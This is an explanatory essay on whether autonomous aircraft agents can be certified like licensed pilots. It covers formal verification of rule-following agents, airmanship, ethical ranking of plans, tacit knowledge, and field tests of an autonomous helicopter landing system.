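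*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes earlier work on aeroplanes that taxi using a neural network to interpret camera images. Researchers recorded how often the network gave each right or wrong answer and used those frequencies in a probabilistic model, much as the Liverpool group did for its imperfect sensor in 2011. They also added guards that monitor the network while it operates. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) is about correcting the perception itself.

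The systems in these studies make far fewer kinds of decision than the Liverpool Executive. Taxiing along a runway or driving around a track mostly requires continual steering, whereas the Executive also has to request clearances, approve routes and divert around closed airspace. The Liverpool proofs therefore cover more of a pilot's decisions, but they assume perfect sensors, whereas these studies allow for errors in learned perception.

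## Is keeping the rules the same as airmanship?

An agent with perfect sensors and flight controls could obey every Rule of the Air and still fly badly, because it might lack airmanship. ICAO's licensing standards define airmanship as the consistent use of good judgement and well-developed knowledge, skills and attitudes to achieve the aims of a flight. Webster and colleagues (2014) describe it as behaviour that people expect of a competent pilot but may not find in the Rules of the Air, such as checking the aircraft's systems before take-off or diverting when the weather changes. They add that airmanship can require a pilot to break a rule for safety.

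One objection to the Liverpool proposal is that an agent may pass every check against the rules and still be a poor pilot, or fail a check and be a good one. A human pilot can fly badly without breaking a rule, for example by continuing towards an airport where the weather is getting worse but is still within legal limits, without considering where else to land. Breaking a rule can also be good flying, as when a pilot enters closed airspace to avoid a collision.

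The law covers some bad flying that no specific rule describes. American regulations forbid anyone to fly carelessly or recklessly in a way that endangers other people or their property. But an engineer cannot turn that rule into a formula without first defining carelessness, which is much the same problem as defining airmanship.

### Lawful departures from the rules

ICAO's Rules of the Air make the pilot in command responsible for following them, but allow a departure when absolutely necessary for safety. Section 91.3 of the American regulations similarly lets the pilot in command depart from the general flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. The FAA may ask for a written report afterwards. A pilot who breaks a rule to save the aircraft may therefore be acting within the law.

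Other fields have stricter laws. Fisher and colleagues report that German law, when they wrote, did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because nobody may endanger one person to save another. So engineers cannot assume that every rule has an emergency exception.

Where the exception exists, it is hard to check. If the formula required the agent to follow a rule unless it believed there was an emergency, an agent that believed every flight was an emergency would pass. The law avoids this because an official can later ask whether the emergency was real and whether the pilot went further than necessary.

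US Airways flight 1549 shows why pilots need some freedom to depart from procedure. In January 2009, the aircraft struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The checklist for losing both engines assumed that the aircraft was much higher, and the crew had time for only part of it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity, before the checklist called for it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that this helped because it kept electrical power and stall protection working. A checklist is a weaker kind of rule than a law, but the captain had to make the same sort of judgment as a pilot deciding whether to break a law.

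Most deliberate departures from procedure are less admirable. In line operations safety audits, trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights and record errors and how crews deal with them. These observers have found that crews who deliberately ignore procedures also tend to make more unintended errors and manage them less well. Ignoring procedures may not cause the other errors, since careless crews may do both. But the finding suggests that strict rule-keeping would protect an agent from a common kind of bad flying, even if it left the agent helpless in some rare emergencies.

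### The airmanship properties of 2014

The Liverpool group responded by adding some airmanship to the examination, using properties it drew from interviews with experts. Webster and colleagues mention 15 airmanship requirements in their introduction, but their list contains 14. The fifteenth may be the property on deleting old fuel readings, which appears later in the paper.

The 14 properties express only ten distinct requirements. The two on closed airspace formalise the same requirement, and the three on checking fuel are special cases of another property on the list.

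| What the pilot or agent should do | What the formulas check | An agent that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pay attention to controllers, traffic, surroundings, fuel, position, route and the aircraft's condition (seven properties) | It keeps polling the subsystem responsible for each | One that asks for instructions and ignores them |
| Keep trying to complete the mission (one) | It keeps the goal until it believes the mission is complete | One that pursues an impossible mission for ever |
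| Stop trying once the mission is complete (one) | It eventually drops the goal and the intention for good | One that takes an hour to stop |
| Check fuel before taxiing, cruising and approaching to land (three) | When it orders a route to begin, it has a belief about the fuel level | One that sets off believing the tank is nearly empty |
| Change a route affected by an airspace closure (two) | After a notice of closure, it eventually puts a diversion into effect | One that accepts a needlessly long diversion |

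Most of the polling properties have the same form. For air traffic control, it is:

□◇(B polled air traffic control)

Together, "always" and "eventually" require the agent to keep polling the subsystem endlessly, but they do not set how often it must poll during the flight. The program keeps running after the aircraft has parked, so on a run that ends at the ramp, an agent could satisfy the formula by polling only there, whereas a pilot who listened to the radio only after parking would not pass a practical test.

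The fuel formulas check that the agent has read the gauge, but not that it draws the right conclusion from the reading. They require it to have a belief about the fuel level before taxiing, but they accept any value. A pilot checks the fuel to decide whether there is enough for the flight and a reserve. None of the 23 properties in the paper requires the agent to have enough fuel.

The property on completing the mission may even discourage airmanship. Pilots have caused many accidents by pressing on to a destination when they should have turned back. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is strict, since it does not let the agent drop a goal it has decided is impossible. They say that allowing this might be better, but chose not to in this case.

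The diversion properties come closest to testing judgment. In the paper's example, a Flight Information Service, which broadcasts safety information to pilots, warns of a smoke cloud five nautical miles in radius and reaching up to 10,000 feet. The weaker formula requires the agent to eventually believe that it has put a diversion into effect. The stronger one requires the agent to ask the Planner for a new route, receive one and order the aircraft to fly it.

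Even here, software other than the agent does much of the reasoning. The environment subsystem determines that the smoke affects the planned route, and the Planner finds a route around it. The formulas check that the agent starts this process and acts on the result. In the FAA's diversion task, applicants have to do this reasoning themselves.

The list therefore captures a pilot's diligence better than their judgment. Diligence matters, and examiners do fail applicants who neglect their checks. Webster and colleagues present the properties only as a sample. The list also includes some things no examiner would think to test, such as whether the agent stops trying once the mission is over. Webster and colleagues say this requirement is "almost too obvious to state" for a human commander, but that engineers cannot take it for granted in software.

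### When the agent turns left

The 2011 study went further by letting a later version of its agent break the head-on rule. Webster and colleagues considered an oncoming aircraft about to turn left, toward the agent's right. If the agent followed the rule and turned right, the two aircraft would move to the same side and could collide. Turning left would separate them.

The group added plans to the agent that use the sensor unit's report of the other aircraft's intention:

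| Reported intention | Side to which the other aircraft will move, as seen by the agent | The agent's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | Left | Right |
| Turn left | Right | Left |
| Unknown | Unknown | Right |

The new agent would fail the original check, which required a right turn whenever an object was approaching. The group therefore replaced that formula with three narrower ones. The one for an aircraft that intends to turn right is:

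□((B object approaching ∧ B its intention is right) → B direction is right)

They checked similar formulas for an aircraft that intends to turn left and for one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three, and the existing properties covering turns near an aerodrome and clearance to taxi.

Webster and colleagues say that in practice this behaviour does not conflict with the Rules of the Air, because a human pilot would be expected to do much the same. They also say that pilots must sometimes disobey the strict rules to stay safe. The two statements are compatible if the law's safety exception applies, but it covers only necessary departures, so the agent would need good grounds for believing that a right turn was dangerous.

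The quality of those grounds depends on the sensor. The head-on rule works well because two pilots who follow it move apart without guessing each other's plans. An agent that makes exceptions gives up some of that protection. Suppose that, in 10,000 head-on encounters, the other pilot turns right 9,800 times and left 200 times, and that the sensor reports the wrong direction 5 per cent of the time.

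The sensor would then report a left turn 680 times, 190 times correctly and 490 times when the other aircraft was turning right. An agent that trusted every report would choose the wrong direction 500 times, including 10 left turns that the sensor missed. An agent that always turned right would be wrong only 200 times. With these figures, the exception makes flying safer only if the sensor's error rate is below 2 per cent, the rate at which other pilots turn left. The three formulas cannot show this because they take the agent's belief about the intention as given.

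### Changing the examination to suit the candidate

The group changed the agent's behaviour, found that the old formula no longer fitted it, and wrote new formulas that did. Nobody would trust an exam result if the examiner had rewritten the marking scheme to match the candidate's answers.

Some such changes have a good reason. The original formula left out the unwritten exception for cases where obeying the rule would be dangerous, so it was a poor translation of what pilots understand the rule to mean. Correcting it is fair, just as it is fair to correct a bad exam question even if a candidate's answer exposed the mistake.

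Whether the correction is fair depends on its source. Webster and colleagues justify the left turn by what a rational pilot would do, without citing an examiner or an official interpretation of the rule. The same group wrote both the plans and the formulas, so the check could succeed even if both contained the same mistaken view of good flying. A regulator could reduce this risk by having independent pilots write the exceptions before seeing the agent. Costello and Xu did something similar by basing their helicopter landing protocol on interviews with the officers who qualify commanders.

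Even a fair formula would test only a little judgment here. Under the general exception, a pilot must recognise when following a rule would be dangerous. The group did this for the agent by identifying one dangerous case and writing plans for it. The agent now follows three rules instead of one. An oncoming aircraft that rolled left and then right would be a fourth case, and the agent would have no plan for weighing the two signs.

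### Choosing the least serious breach

Engineers can avoid writing a separate exception for every case by ranking what the agent should avoid. The agent can then compare its options when every one breaks a rule or causes harm. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof that such an agent chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". The earlier requirement that an agent never choose a known danger gives no guidance when every option is dangerous, and ranking addresses that weakness.

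Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, describe how such an agent works. They extended Gwendolen into a new language called Ethan, in which the agent follows these steps:

1. It uses its ordinary plans, which the researchers assume are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air.
2. If it has no suitable plan, or has tried one without success, it asks an external planner for others.
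3. The planner returns new plans and labels each with the concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people".
4. The agent compares the labels and carries out the plan with the least serious violations.

To compare two plans, the agent looks first at the worst violation in each. If one plan's worst violation is less serious, it chooses that plan. If they are equally serious, it looks for the plan with fewer violations of that rank, and then compares the lower ranks.

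In one example, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A piloted aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights stand on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The concerns, from least to most serious, are damage to the unmanned aircraft (1), hitting airport equipment (2), hitting a person (3) and hitting a piloted aircraft (4).

| Option | Concerns at risk | Most serious rank |
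|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport equipment (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), person (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight ahead | Piloted aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. No programmer had to write a plan for this combination of failed brakes, lights and people. A ranking of four concerns can settle many such choices. There are 16 possible sets of violations, counting the empty set, and the ranking determines which set is preferable in each of the 120 possible pairs.

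The ranking also handles the left turn better. In another example, breaking the head-on rule or the 500-foot rule has rank 2, hitting an object has rank 3 and hitting another aircraft has rank 4. If a right turn has failed to remove the danger, a left turn that breaks only the head-on rule is better than a plan that risks a collision. The engineer does not have to change the property to permit the left turn, because it still requires the agent to choose the least serious violation.

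### What the ranking leaves to other people and programs

The proof depends on the planner's labels. In the brake example, if the planner had overlooked the person on the right, it would have labelled the right turn only with damage to the aircraft. The agent would then have preferred the right turn to the left and steered towards the person, even though its choice was correct according to its beliefs.

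In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) study a different arrangement, in which a separate "governor" uses a "consequence engine" to predict the result of each action a robot could take, then removes the less ethical options. This gives engineers a particular component to examine, but the choice still depends on accurate predictions.

A mistake in the ranking would be just as dangerous. The program printed for the brake example reverses the numbers in the text, with 4 for damage to the unmanned aircraft and 1 for hitting a piloted one. If the agent applied the paper's written definition to those numbers, it would continue straight ahead into the piloted aircraft. The agent in the study turned left, so the mismatch is probably only in the notation. But a model checker given the wrong ranking would confirm that the agent followed it.

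The ranking also ignores probability and degree, because Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person would count as much as a near certainty if the planner attached the label to both. To avoid that tiny risk, the agent would accept the certain destruction of its own aircraft. Pilots accept small risks to people on the ground on every flight, so a usable ranking would need a threshold below which the planner left the label off.

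Somebody must also choose the order. Under the paper's general policy, damage to property is less serious than damage to the unmanned aircraft, but the brake example reverses this order. Dennis and colleagues let the order depend on the phase of flight, and there may be good reasons for the change, but an engineer has to settle each case. They developed their scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, and a regulator would probably want to consult more people.

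Wider consultation may not produce an answer. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that collecting values from the people affected does not guarantee that a system is correct. A model checker can show that an agent follows a particular ranking, but it cannot settle a disagreement about which ranking is right.

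### Principles above rules

In their roadmap for certification, Fisher and colleagues place these kinds of decision in three layers:

- **Reactions.** Software responds directly to what it senses, as an autopilot does when it keeps an aircraft on its heading.
- **Rules.** The system applies written rules to a description of its situation. Fisher and colleagues knew of no industrial system that worked at this level, and give the imaginary example of an autopilot that uses a machine-readable version of the Rules of the Air.
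- **Principles.** The system uses general principles and priorities when a situation is new or following the rules would be wrong. They say that only human pilots have so far shown this kind of airmanship.

The Liverpool Executive was a research prototype of the rules layer. The 2011 agent that could turn left also belonged to that layer, since its exceptions were additional rules. Ethan begins to use principles, because it applies general priorities to plans its programmers did not write.

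Fisher and colleagues consider BDI agents suitable for the principles layer. For example, an agent might want to save both lives and the aircraft, but believe that saving lives matters more. If it found that it could not do both, it would sacrifice the aircraft.

The framework divides the examination accordingly. Regulators could supply the rules in logical form, which would remove some of the translation the Liverpool group had to do. Fisher and colleagues do not expect regulators to provide formal rules for the principles layer, but think regulators could suggest principles and priorities. They also recommend studying how people obtain licences, to find out what the system needs to know and when it may break a rule.

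One example is an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash near a geofence, a boundary it is not supposed to cross. The area beyond the boundary is empty, but the near side is full of people. A remote pilot should tell air traffic control and cross the boundary. Engineers could test in simulation whether an agent does the same, or use a model checker if its priorities are explicit in the program.

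This weakens the objection from airmanship. A regulator can ask pilots which rules may override others and check that an agent respects those priorities, which would test part of a pilot's judgment as well as obedience to the rules. But the framework is a proposal for organising the work, and does not itself show that an agent can cope with events its designers did not expect.

### Situations without a rule or a ranking

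An agent like Ethan starts to reason about ethics only when it has no suitable plan or detects that a plan has failed. If its sensors don't recognise cattle on the runway during a normal landing, its ordinary plan appears to be working, so nothing prompts it to look for another, however good its ranking is.

The ranking also covers only the outcomes on the list. Suppose a damaged aircraft could either leak poisonous cargo into a reservoir or fly for another ten minutes and land in a field. If nobody had listed pollution as a concern, the planner could not label the first option as polluting, and the agent would treat the leak as harmless.

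People often recognise dangers that no one has listed. Fisher and colleagues mention an aircraft whose engine exploded, setting off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. An agent might have a separate plan for each alert and still fail to trace them to a single cause. Fisher and colleagues also note that not every fault that would be obvious to a person has a sensor.

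The agent also needs a person or program to supply its options. If an agent had been flying US Airways 1549 with a planner that proposed only runways, it would have chosen the least dangerous runway on the list. The proof that it picked the most ethical available plan would still have been valid, even if the aircraft could not reach any of those runways. The agent could have chosen the river only if an engineer had designed the planner to consider water as a place to land.

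## Can a pilot's tacit skill be examined in a machine?

The captain of US Airways 1549 recognised within about a minute that he might have to land on the river. An engineer could add rivers to a planner's list of landing places, but the captain also had to judge which places the aircraft could still reach. Such skill rests partly on tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. For example, pilots agree that they judge their height in the last seconds of a landing mainly by eye, but they cannot explain how.

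This leads to an objection that more rules and rankings do not obviously answer:

1. A pilot's licence certifies the ability to recognise situations and respond to them well.
2. Neither the pilot nor the examiner can fully describe that ability.
3. A model checker tests only the properties that somebody has written down.
4. So any list of properties leaves out part of what a licence certifies, and an agent that passes every check has not shown what a licensed pilot has shown.

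The second step could mean that pilots cannot describe the skill, although researchers might be able to after measuring it. It could also mean that nobody could ever describe it. Only the stronger claim implies that any list must be incomplete. The weaker claim still matters to the Liverpool proposal, because the group drew its airmanship properties from interviews, which capture only what people can say.

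### Knowing how to do something

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known argument that skill differs from knowledge of facts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued against the idea that people act intelligently by consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can choose and apply a rule well or badly. If doing it well meant consulting another rule, they would need a third rule to apply the second, and so on, and would never begin to act.

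A Gwendolen agent avoids this regress because its interpreter runs a plan whose trigger and guard match, without assessing whether the plan is sensible. But the programmer still has to judge, before the flight, whether the plan suits the situation.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve. For a given lean, the curve must be tighter at lower speeds, with its curvature inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This rule describes the skill, but most cyclists don't know it, and learning it would not help them ride.

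### Five stages of flying

With US Air Force funding, Stuart Dreyfus, an operations researcher, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, developed these ideas into a theory of training. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), they argue that people begin with abstract rules and depend less on them as they gain experience.

| Stage | What guides the person | Example from flying |
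|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can recognise | Reads an instrument and moves a control in response |
| Competence | Guidelines about patterns learned from examples | Recognises that the aircraft is close to stalling and corrects it |
| Proficiency | Maxims applied to a whole situation, seen in the light of a goal | Concentrates on the approach path when landing and ignores the ground beyond the runway |
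| Expertise | An immediate response to a familiar kind of situation | Has the experience of flying, rather than of operating an aeroplane |
| Mastery | The expert's ability, without any attention to one's own performance | Becomes completely absorbed in the flight |

A Gwendolen plan, like a novice's rule, specifies an action to take when certain facts hold. On the Dreyfus account, an agent with 44 such plans is a novice, and with 44,000 it would have more knowledge but still be a novice.

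In an earlier report, *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models of Aircraft Pilot Emergency Response Behavior*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979) predicted that teaching pilots to identify emergencies from lists of facts would produce "at best, advanced novice behavior". One reason was that pilots take longer to work through more categories, which is less of a problem for a computer. They also thought instructors recognise emergencies by their resemblance to remembered ones, so any list an instructor writes only approximates the basis of their own judgment. This second reason still applies when the list is given to a computer.

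The evidence for the five stages is thin. The flying examples come from interviews with pilots and from instruction manuals. Dreyfus and Dreyfus defend this by arguing that laboratory tasks remove the familiarity that experts rely on. They cite one experiment, in which 24 people had to work out which items to turn over to test a rule. Twenty-two succeeded when the items were envelopes and the rule concerned postage, but only seven did when the same logic was applied to arbitrary symbols. This suggests that people reason better about familiar things, but it does not show that experts have stopped using rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that no argument in principle excludes the possibility that the brain follows rules unconsciously.

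In 1979 they wrote that formal computer models could not recognise faces or read handwriting accurately. Computers now do both, mostly with software that learns from examples. This counts against the claim that machines cannot have such skills, but it fits the narrower claim that hand-written rules are a poor way to produce them. The narrower claim still applies to the Liverpool agent, which is hand-written.

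Dreyfus and Dreyfus's theory also weakens the objection, because it implies that intuition works best in familiar kinds of situations and explicit reasoning takes over in strange ones. If the controls stop responding and nothing in the pilot's experience resembles this, the pilot reasons from principles learned in training, concludes that a device has failed, and remembers the instruction to eject. Engineers have a better chance of writing down this reasoning than the intuition. They would find it harder to write down how the pilot first notices that the situation is no longer what it seemed to be.

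### Where experienced pilots look

Researchers can study some tacit skill without asking pilots to explain it, by recording where they look or how quickly they notice a fault. *Visual Scanning* (De Maio, Parkinson and colleagues, 1976) found that instructor pilots detected abnormal instrument readings faster and more accurately than student pilots. The students checked the instruments in a systematic order, but the instructors followed no pattern that the researchers could detect. Dreyfus and Dreyfus took this as evidence that the instructors no longer relied on rules.

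Later work suggests that experts' scanning has a structure. In *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise*, Lounis, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 16 professional pilots and 16 novices as they landed by hand in a simulator. Each person landed three times, with a second task to vary the difficulty. Scanning strategies differed with expertise. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* (2026) cites reviews of 50 and 79 eye-tracking studies and describes experienced pilots' gaze as more organised than beginners', with more efficient paths and more attention to the instruments that matter for the task. The instructors of 1976 may have scanned in an order that changed with the situation, which a researcher looking for a fixed order would have missed.

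These findings favour the weaker reading of the objection. Experts have a skill they did not learn as a list and cannot recite, but measurement can recover part of it. The findings also make interviews look less reliable as a source of properties. Helicopter pilots in one experiment overestimated how often they looked outside and underestimated how often they checked their instruments, so engineers who wrote a formula from those pilots' accounts would have specified something the pilots did not do.

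The FAA prescribes a systematic pattern for scanning the sky for traffic. Colvin, Dodhia and Dismukes noted in *Is Pilots' Visual Scanning Adequate to Avoid Mid-Air Collisions?* that little published research described the patterns pilots actually use or how well they work. Yet for decades examiners had been passing pilots as able to look out for traffic.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

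In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what prevents people from putting it into words. His classification helps show which part of an autonomous aircraft would have to replace each piece of a pilot's skill.

| Tacit knowledge | Why it stays unspoken | Example from flying | What would have to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has needed or thought to say it | An old fuel reading is no guide to the fuel left now | The agent's plans and the properties engineers check |
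| Somatic | It depends on the human body and brain | Holding a steady turn; sensing an approaching stall | Sensors and the flight control system |
| Collective | It belongs to a community and changes with it | Knowing what a controller will take a remark to mean | No component of the Liverpool design |

Relational knowledge is the easiest to deal with. The Liverpool group's property on fuel beliefs made explicit something too obvious for a flying instructor to mention. Engineers can keep adding such properties as long as somebody notices what is missing, but they have no test for whether they have finished.

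Collins does not regard somatic knowledge as a barrier to machines, since a machine may be able to use a formula that a person can't. An aeroplane in a level turn, for example, needs a bank angle φ that satisfies

tan φ = vω/g

where v is its speed, ω its rate of turn and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 160 knots, a turn of three degrees a second needs a bank of about 24 degrees. A pilot learns to hold the turn through practice, with the horizon and the instruments as a guide. The flight control system can calculate the angle many times a second.

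Collective knowledge is the difficult part. Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding one in traffic, which requires understanding how drivers in that country behave and what a glance or gesture means. People learn this by living among others who know it, and Collins argues that nobody knows how to make a machine learn it that way. Much of the radio conversation between pilots and controllers depends on collective knowledge, but the simulated controller in the Liverpool studies doesn't require any.

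### Writing down how to choose a landing place

Landing a US Navy helicopter at an unprepared site, such as a field beside a road or a gap between buildings, is a practical test of how much judgment engineers can write down. Pilots complete a syllabus that includes 17 training events and 36 flight hours on this task before they qualify as aircraft commanders.

Costello and Xu turned the Navy's landing checklist into eight yes-or-no assessments for an H-60 helicopter:

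| Assessment | Condition for landing |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | No more than 5 degrees forwards or backwards and 2 degrees sideways |
| Obstruction | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | A headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | At least 10 per cent in reserve throughout the approach |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
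| Way in | A valid route to a hover above the site |
| Escape route | A valid route back to the starting point |

Eight yes-or-no answers give 256 combinations, and the helicopter may land only if all eight are passes. The software first checks that the helicopter has enough fuel, then assesses a site, plans the approach, and repeats the checks until the helicopter lands. If an assessment fails during the approach, the helicopter flies the escape route and the software starts again with another site. If the fuel falls too low, the helicopter returns to base.

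Within these limits, the software may choose where to land. Costello and Xu give the example of an empty American football field at sea level on a calm day. The goalposts rule out the two ends, but any spot between the 15-yard lines is acceptable, and nobody can predict which one the software will choose. A regulator would therefore certify that the helicopter will stay within the limits, without specifying the exact spot.

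Costello and Xu wrote the conditions in the language of PVS, a program that checks logical proofs, and applied them to 11 imaginary sites. The specification accepted the one site that met every condition and rejected the other ten, which each failed one. They state that this is not a formal verification of the software.

The specification leaves more to judgment than the table suggests. Size, slope, wind, power and elevation have numerical limits, but the condition on obstructions only restates the question a pilot has to answer. A tumbleweed may blow away in the rotor downwash, whereas a stout bush under one side of the helicopter can tip it over. Pilots learn to tell the difference from the air. Costello and Xu assume that the software "can properly classify obstructions as threat or no threat", and the naval commanders' approval of the protocol depended on that assumption.

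### From a training ground to the desert

No helicopter flew with this specification. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu instead examined flights from 2017 and 2018 by an older demonstration system that Aurora Flight Sciences had built for the US Office of Naval Research. The system flew a modified UH-1 helicopter and used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to map the ground in three dimensions. A qualified pilot was on board throughout and could take over.

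Costello and colleagues sorted the flights into the two stages of a naval test programme. Developmental testing determines whether a system meets its contract, and operational testing determines whether it can do its job in realistic conditions.

| | Quantico, Virginia | Twentynine Palms, California |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as | Developmental test | Operational test |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 (the figures for single flights add up to 47) |
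| Obstacles | Cases and a golf cart that the test team put there | Whatever was on the ground |
| Standard | The contract's requirements | The opinion of the safety pilot |
| Verdict | Pass | "Not effective or suitable" |

At Quantico, the test team placed cases around the landing area to see whether the software would find a clear spot. They also drove a golf cart into the chosen spot during the approach, and the helicopter broke off and flew its escape route. It met every requirement in all 33 landings.

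Even so, the safety pilot did not always like the software's choices. On one flight it picked a spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, although both met the contract. The software stopped searching when it found any acceptable spot, whereas a good pilot looks for the best one. On another flight, some senior Marine officers were waiting to inspect the helicopter. The software had no information about them, and the safety pilot took over to land nearer to them.

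In California, the helicopter carried supplies to Marines on exercise in the desert, and the Marines chose the landing areas. Three problems appeared:

- **Shrubs.** The software treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle. On the first flight it accepted only two of four landing areas, although the safety pilot thought the helicopter could have landed in a rejected one with care and good teamwork. On a later flight the Marines needed water, and the safety pilot had to land by hand because the software could not find a spot among the plants.
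- **Sandbags.** Marines had laid out sandbags on a dirt runway to show the pilot where to land, which is a standard procedure. The software classified them as obstacles and chose somewhere else.
- **Margins.** The contract required a clear radius of 10 metres and another 10 metres to the nearest obstacle. The rotor of a UH-1 reaches about 7.4 metres from its centre, so the software needed more than seven times the area that the rotor covers.

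Costello and colleagues report that none of the software's decisions would have been unsafe. They still concluded that the Navy would not have cleared it, and senior officers who qualify aircraft commanders agreed unanimously that it could not be trusted to make a qualified pilot's decisions.

The study supports the objection less strongly than this verdict suggests. Shrubs in a desert are foreseeable, and the oversized margin was chosen for a demonstration. The later specification's 75-foot circle has about a third of the area, so it might have allowed some of the landings that the older software refused. The Marines' procedures already covered what the sandbags meant, and a programmer could have added this to the software. In Collins's terms, much of what the software lacked was relational knowledge that nobody had passed on. The field problems also all concerned landing places and none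 involved an equipment failure, so the flights provide little evidence about judgment in an emergency.

The result still shows how people discover such knowledge. The contract seemed complete at Quantico, where the people who knew its requirements had also arranged the obstacles. Its omissions became obvious only when people with other concerns chose the sites. Engineers could add a rule for sandbags, but the next unit might use coloured panels, or a Marine might wave the helicopter away from soft ground. A pilot would probably understand both signals, because pilots know that people on the ground try to help them land.

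### Judging what the machine does

One reply is that examiners watch applicants fly and have never inspected their inner skill, so they could watch a machine in the same way. Ryle would have agreed, since he thought that skill shows in performance and is not a hidden process behind it.

The safety pilot in California showed that a person can examine tacit skill in a machine. He could recognize a poor landing spot without a complete definition of a good one, and his judgments exposed faults that the contract's requirements had missed. But one test pilot flew all 15 flights, and another might have disagreed with him about some of the spots.

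The reply does not show that model checking can replace the examination, because the reply itself relies on an examiner and a flight. It also replaces the problem of describing the skill with the problem of judging how much a good performance proves. An examiner who sees a person fly well can form expectations about how that person will handle new situations, but the 33 successful landings at Quantico did not justify the same expectations of the machine.

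### Reaching the same result by other means

A machine does not have to see or think as a pilot does. When a helicopter lands in a desert, its rotor can cause a brownout, throwing up so much dust that the crew lose sight of the ground. Engineers testing a landing system feared that the dust would also confuse its lidar, but on one flight in California the system landed in what the safety pilot considered a complete brownout. It did not need the human skill of landing by eye, which would have been of limited use in the dust.

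This reply meets the objection wherever somebody can state what counts as success. "Touch down on a clear, level spot" is such a standard, and a regulator need not care whether the pilot meets it with eyes or lasers. The reply does not help when people can recognise success but cannot define it. Costello and colleagues recommend that future software score each spot and look for the best. Somebody would then have to decide how many metres of clearance to give up for a shorter walk for the Marines, and an experienced pilot makes that comparison without assigning numbers.

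They also suggest training the software on images, so that it can learn that a thin bush may be acceptable where a small rock is not. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think people learn in a similar way, from examples instead of definitions. Training on images would also mean giving up the readable rules that the Liverpool argument depends on.

### Leaving the handling to the flight control system

The agent in the Liverpool design makes only a pilot's decisions, so the design's supporters can reply that most tacit skill lies outside the agent's role. This is a good answer for control movements, because engineers already certify automatic flight controls and a machine can use the formula for a turn instead of a pilot's feel for one.

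Perception is harder to transfer to a machine. A person tells a tumbleweed from a bush by bodily skill, and the agent's choice depends on the same distinction. If engineers assign that task to the sensors, they only move a judgment that nobody could specify to another part of the system. A pilot also has some sense of when the view is too poor to rely on. Costello's thesis, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, treats this as a separate problem and uses simulation to demonstrate an objective measure of when degraded sensors no longer support a sound decision. Such a measure could replace part of the pilot's sense of doubt, but only for the kinds of degradation that engineers have modelled.

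### Licensed pilots fail too

Qualified naval pilots have died attempting landings of this kind, and no licence guarantees that its holder will cope with a situation nobody has seen before. The reply is therefore partly right, since it would be unreasonable to reject an agent merely because it could fail in some situation.

It does not show that the agent is as good as a pilot. To test that, researchers would need to give both the same unfamiliar situations and compare the results. The flights in California come closest to such a test, but the safety pilot knew the software's choice before he gave his own opinion, and Costello and colleagues do not report how often other pilots would have refused the same sites.

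The software in California also made a different kind of error from the pilots who died. It rejected places where it could have landed, while they tried to land where they should not have. Rejecting a usable site is the safer mistake for a helicopter with enough fuel to go elsewhere, even if it leaves Marines without water. But an aircraft that has lost its engine has to choose among sites that all fail the checklist.

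## Could a flight test license an agent that cannot be proved correct?

If an agent has learned from examples and has no readable plans, a regulator could apply the comparison with pilots differently, by watching how the agent flies without examining its inner workings.

### Nobody reads a pilot's neurons

Mark Roboff, who chaired an international committee on aviation AI standards, argues for this approach in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*. His committee found no clear way to certify a neural network under existing standards, mainly because engineers cannot follow its reasoning the way they can follow the logic of ordinary software.

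Roboff observes that examiners rely on ground school and a flight test to assess pilots. They do not read a pilot's neurons, and would not understand the signals if they did. In his analogy, ground school corresponds to a neural network's training data, so engineers must ask whether the data represent the real world. The flight test corresponds to the simulators and procedures that engineers use to check the network, and they must decide what those should include.

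Regulators already trust human pilots without being able to inspect their reasoning. However, the analogy does not show that the flight test justifies this trust, because an examiner interprets a short test using everything people know about one another. Roboff's own version of the analogy also includes the agent's education, not just its behaviour.

### A licence with limits

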